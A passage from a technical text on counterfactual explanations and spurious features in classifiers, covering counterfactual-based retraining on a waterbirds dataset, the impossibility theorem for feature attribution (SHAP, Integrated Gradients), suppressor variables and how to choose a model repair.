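Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, did not use a teacher. They used the S-CFE search described earlier to change each training image until a classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then trained a new classifier on the changed images, with the chosen classes as labels. These labels are often wrong. For example, a picture of a land bird may be labeled a water bird. But random labels are unrelated to the original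 backgrounds, so the new classifier has to learn mainly from the changes.

On a dataset in which water birds mostly appear in front of water, the new classifier was 76% accurate for the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 65% after ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.5%. When the counterfactuals came from a plain L2 search, accuracy for the worst combination was 63%. This suggests that the sparse, realistic counterfactuals changed the birds more and the backgrounds less, although Sadiku and colleagues didn't measure where the changes fell.

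The two repairs need opposite kinds of counterfactual. CFKD learns from those that change the shortcut feature and discards the rest. Training a new classifier on the target labels should work only if the counterfactuals mostly change relevant features, because otherwise the classifier would learn the shortcut.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) presents a well-known negative result that seems to rule out using explanations to find spurious features. It studies methods that give each feature a score and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's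 score depends only on its own function. The popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem is about someone who sees only these scores and wants to know how the model behaves close to an input, for instance whether it responds to a certain feature there. Let the sensitivity and specificity of their test be its worst-case rates of correct answers when the model does and doesn't respond. For any such test,

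$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Guessing does just as well. The theorem assumes that the model could be any function in a rich class, including those that ordinary neural networks can represent, and that some baseline inputs lie outside the region of interest.

To see why, suppose there is one feature, the input is 1, and the only baseline input is 0. Completeness then requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$.

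- Model A rises from 0 to 1 between the inputs 0 and 0.5, then stays flat. The score is 1, but small changes around the input 1 have no effect.
- Model B falls from 0 to −1 between 0 and 0.5, then rises steadily and passes through 0 at the input 1. The score is 0, but raising the input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2.

The score depends on how the model behaves far from the input, so it can take any value regardless of the model's behaviour nearby. The proof constructs a model for every combination of possible score and nearby behaviour.

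The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues found similar results in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tried to predict from the scores whether the networks responded to small changes in a feature. Predictions based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data but not on images.

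This result doesn't carry over directly to counterfactual explanations, which don't produce scores that sum to a total. A counterfactual also includes a direct observation of the model. If changing only feature $s$ changes the output, the model responds to $s$, however it behaves elsewhere. In the example, trying an input of 1.1 distinguishes model B from model A.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that querying the model in this way works, as long as the output can't change arbitrarily fast. The number of queries needed depends heavily on the number of features. Suppose we want to detect whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by at least 1%. By their formula, five random queries find such an effect 92% of the time for a single feature, but ten features together take about 20,000 queries. Counterfactual search can have the same difficulty. A counterfactual that changes $s$ alone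 proves that the model uses $s$, but failing to find one proves little unless the search was exhaustive.

"Spurious" also has a narrower meaning in the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues ask only whether the model responds to a feature that it should ignore. This is separate from whether the feature is related to the outcome, which a search can't determine from the model alone.

The suppressor example shows this. Its best weights, 1 and −1.01, would also be best if the noises in $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent and equally large, and $x_2$ averaged −1.01 for one class and 1.01 for the other. The classifier is the same in both cases, so every search gives the same counterfactuals, although $x_2$ is pure noise in the first case and highly informative in the second.

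Data can settle the question, because the covariance between $x_2$ and the classifier's score is exactly zero in the first world and nonzero in the second. This check works for linear models, but it could miss features that matter only in combination, like the coin tosses.

### Deciding what to repair

When an explanation changes a spurious feature, the tester should first use the checks described earlier to find out whether the model uses that feature. If it doesn't, the problem comes from the search, and the model doesn't need to change. The tester can undo the needless changes, which takes some extra checks, or switch to an exact search, which prevents the problem but can take minutes per explanation.

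If the model does use the feature, the right repair depends on what kind of feature it is.

If the spurious feature is pure noise, the obvious repair is to remove it and retrain the model. This takes one training run and will change some decisions, including ones that people have already received explanations for. The developer also has to know that the feature is noise, which is easy in a test but hard with real data.

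If the feature is a **suppressor variable**, removing it makes the model worse. In the example from Wilming and colleagues, the error rate would rise from about 3% to 13%. It is better to keep the model and forbid explanations from changing the suppressor variable. In the original units, this raises the L1 distance only from 0.99 to 1, and the L2 distance from 0.70 to 1.

When a model relies on a shortcut feature, the model needs repair, and a cleaner explanation would only hide the problem. CFKD requires an image generator, thousands of counterfactuals and someone qualified to judge them, and it used the most computation of the five methods that Delzer and Bender compared. The method that used the least retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set of images. It took few training rounds but usually helped much less, and it requires knowing which images contain the shortcut.

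Another option for decision systems is to switch from the absolute criterion to the relative one. In the newsvendor experiment, the relative criterion mostly kept noise out of the explanations even though the forests used it. But users then no longer learn when the system would recommend their decision. Keeping the absolute criterion and forbidding changes to the spurious features may leave no explanation. In the earlier example with three orders, the only absolute explanation changed the spurious feature.

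These restrictions make the explanations look better without changing the model, which is a problem if an auditor sees only the restricted explanations. It seems sensible to run the search both with and without the restrictions and give the results to different people. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant on £43,000 that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and show the auditor that a different last digit would also have been enough.
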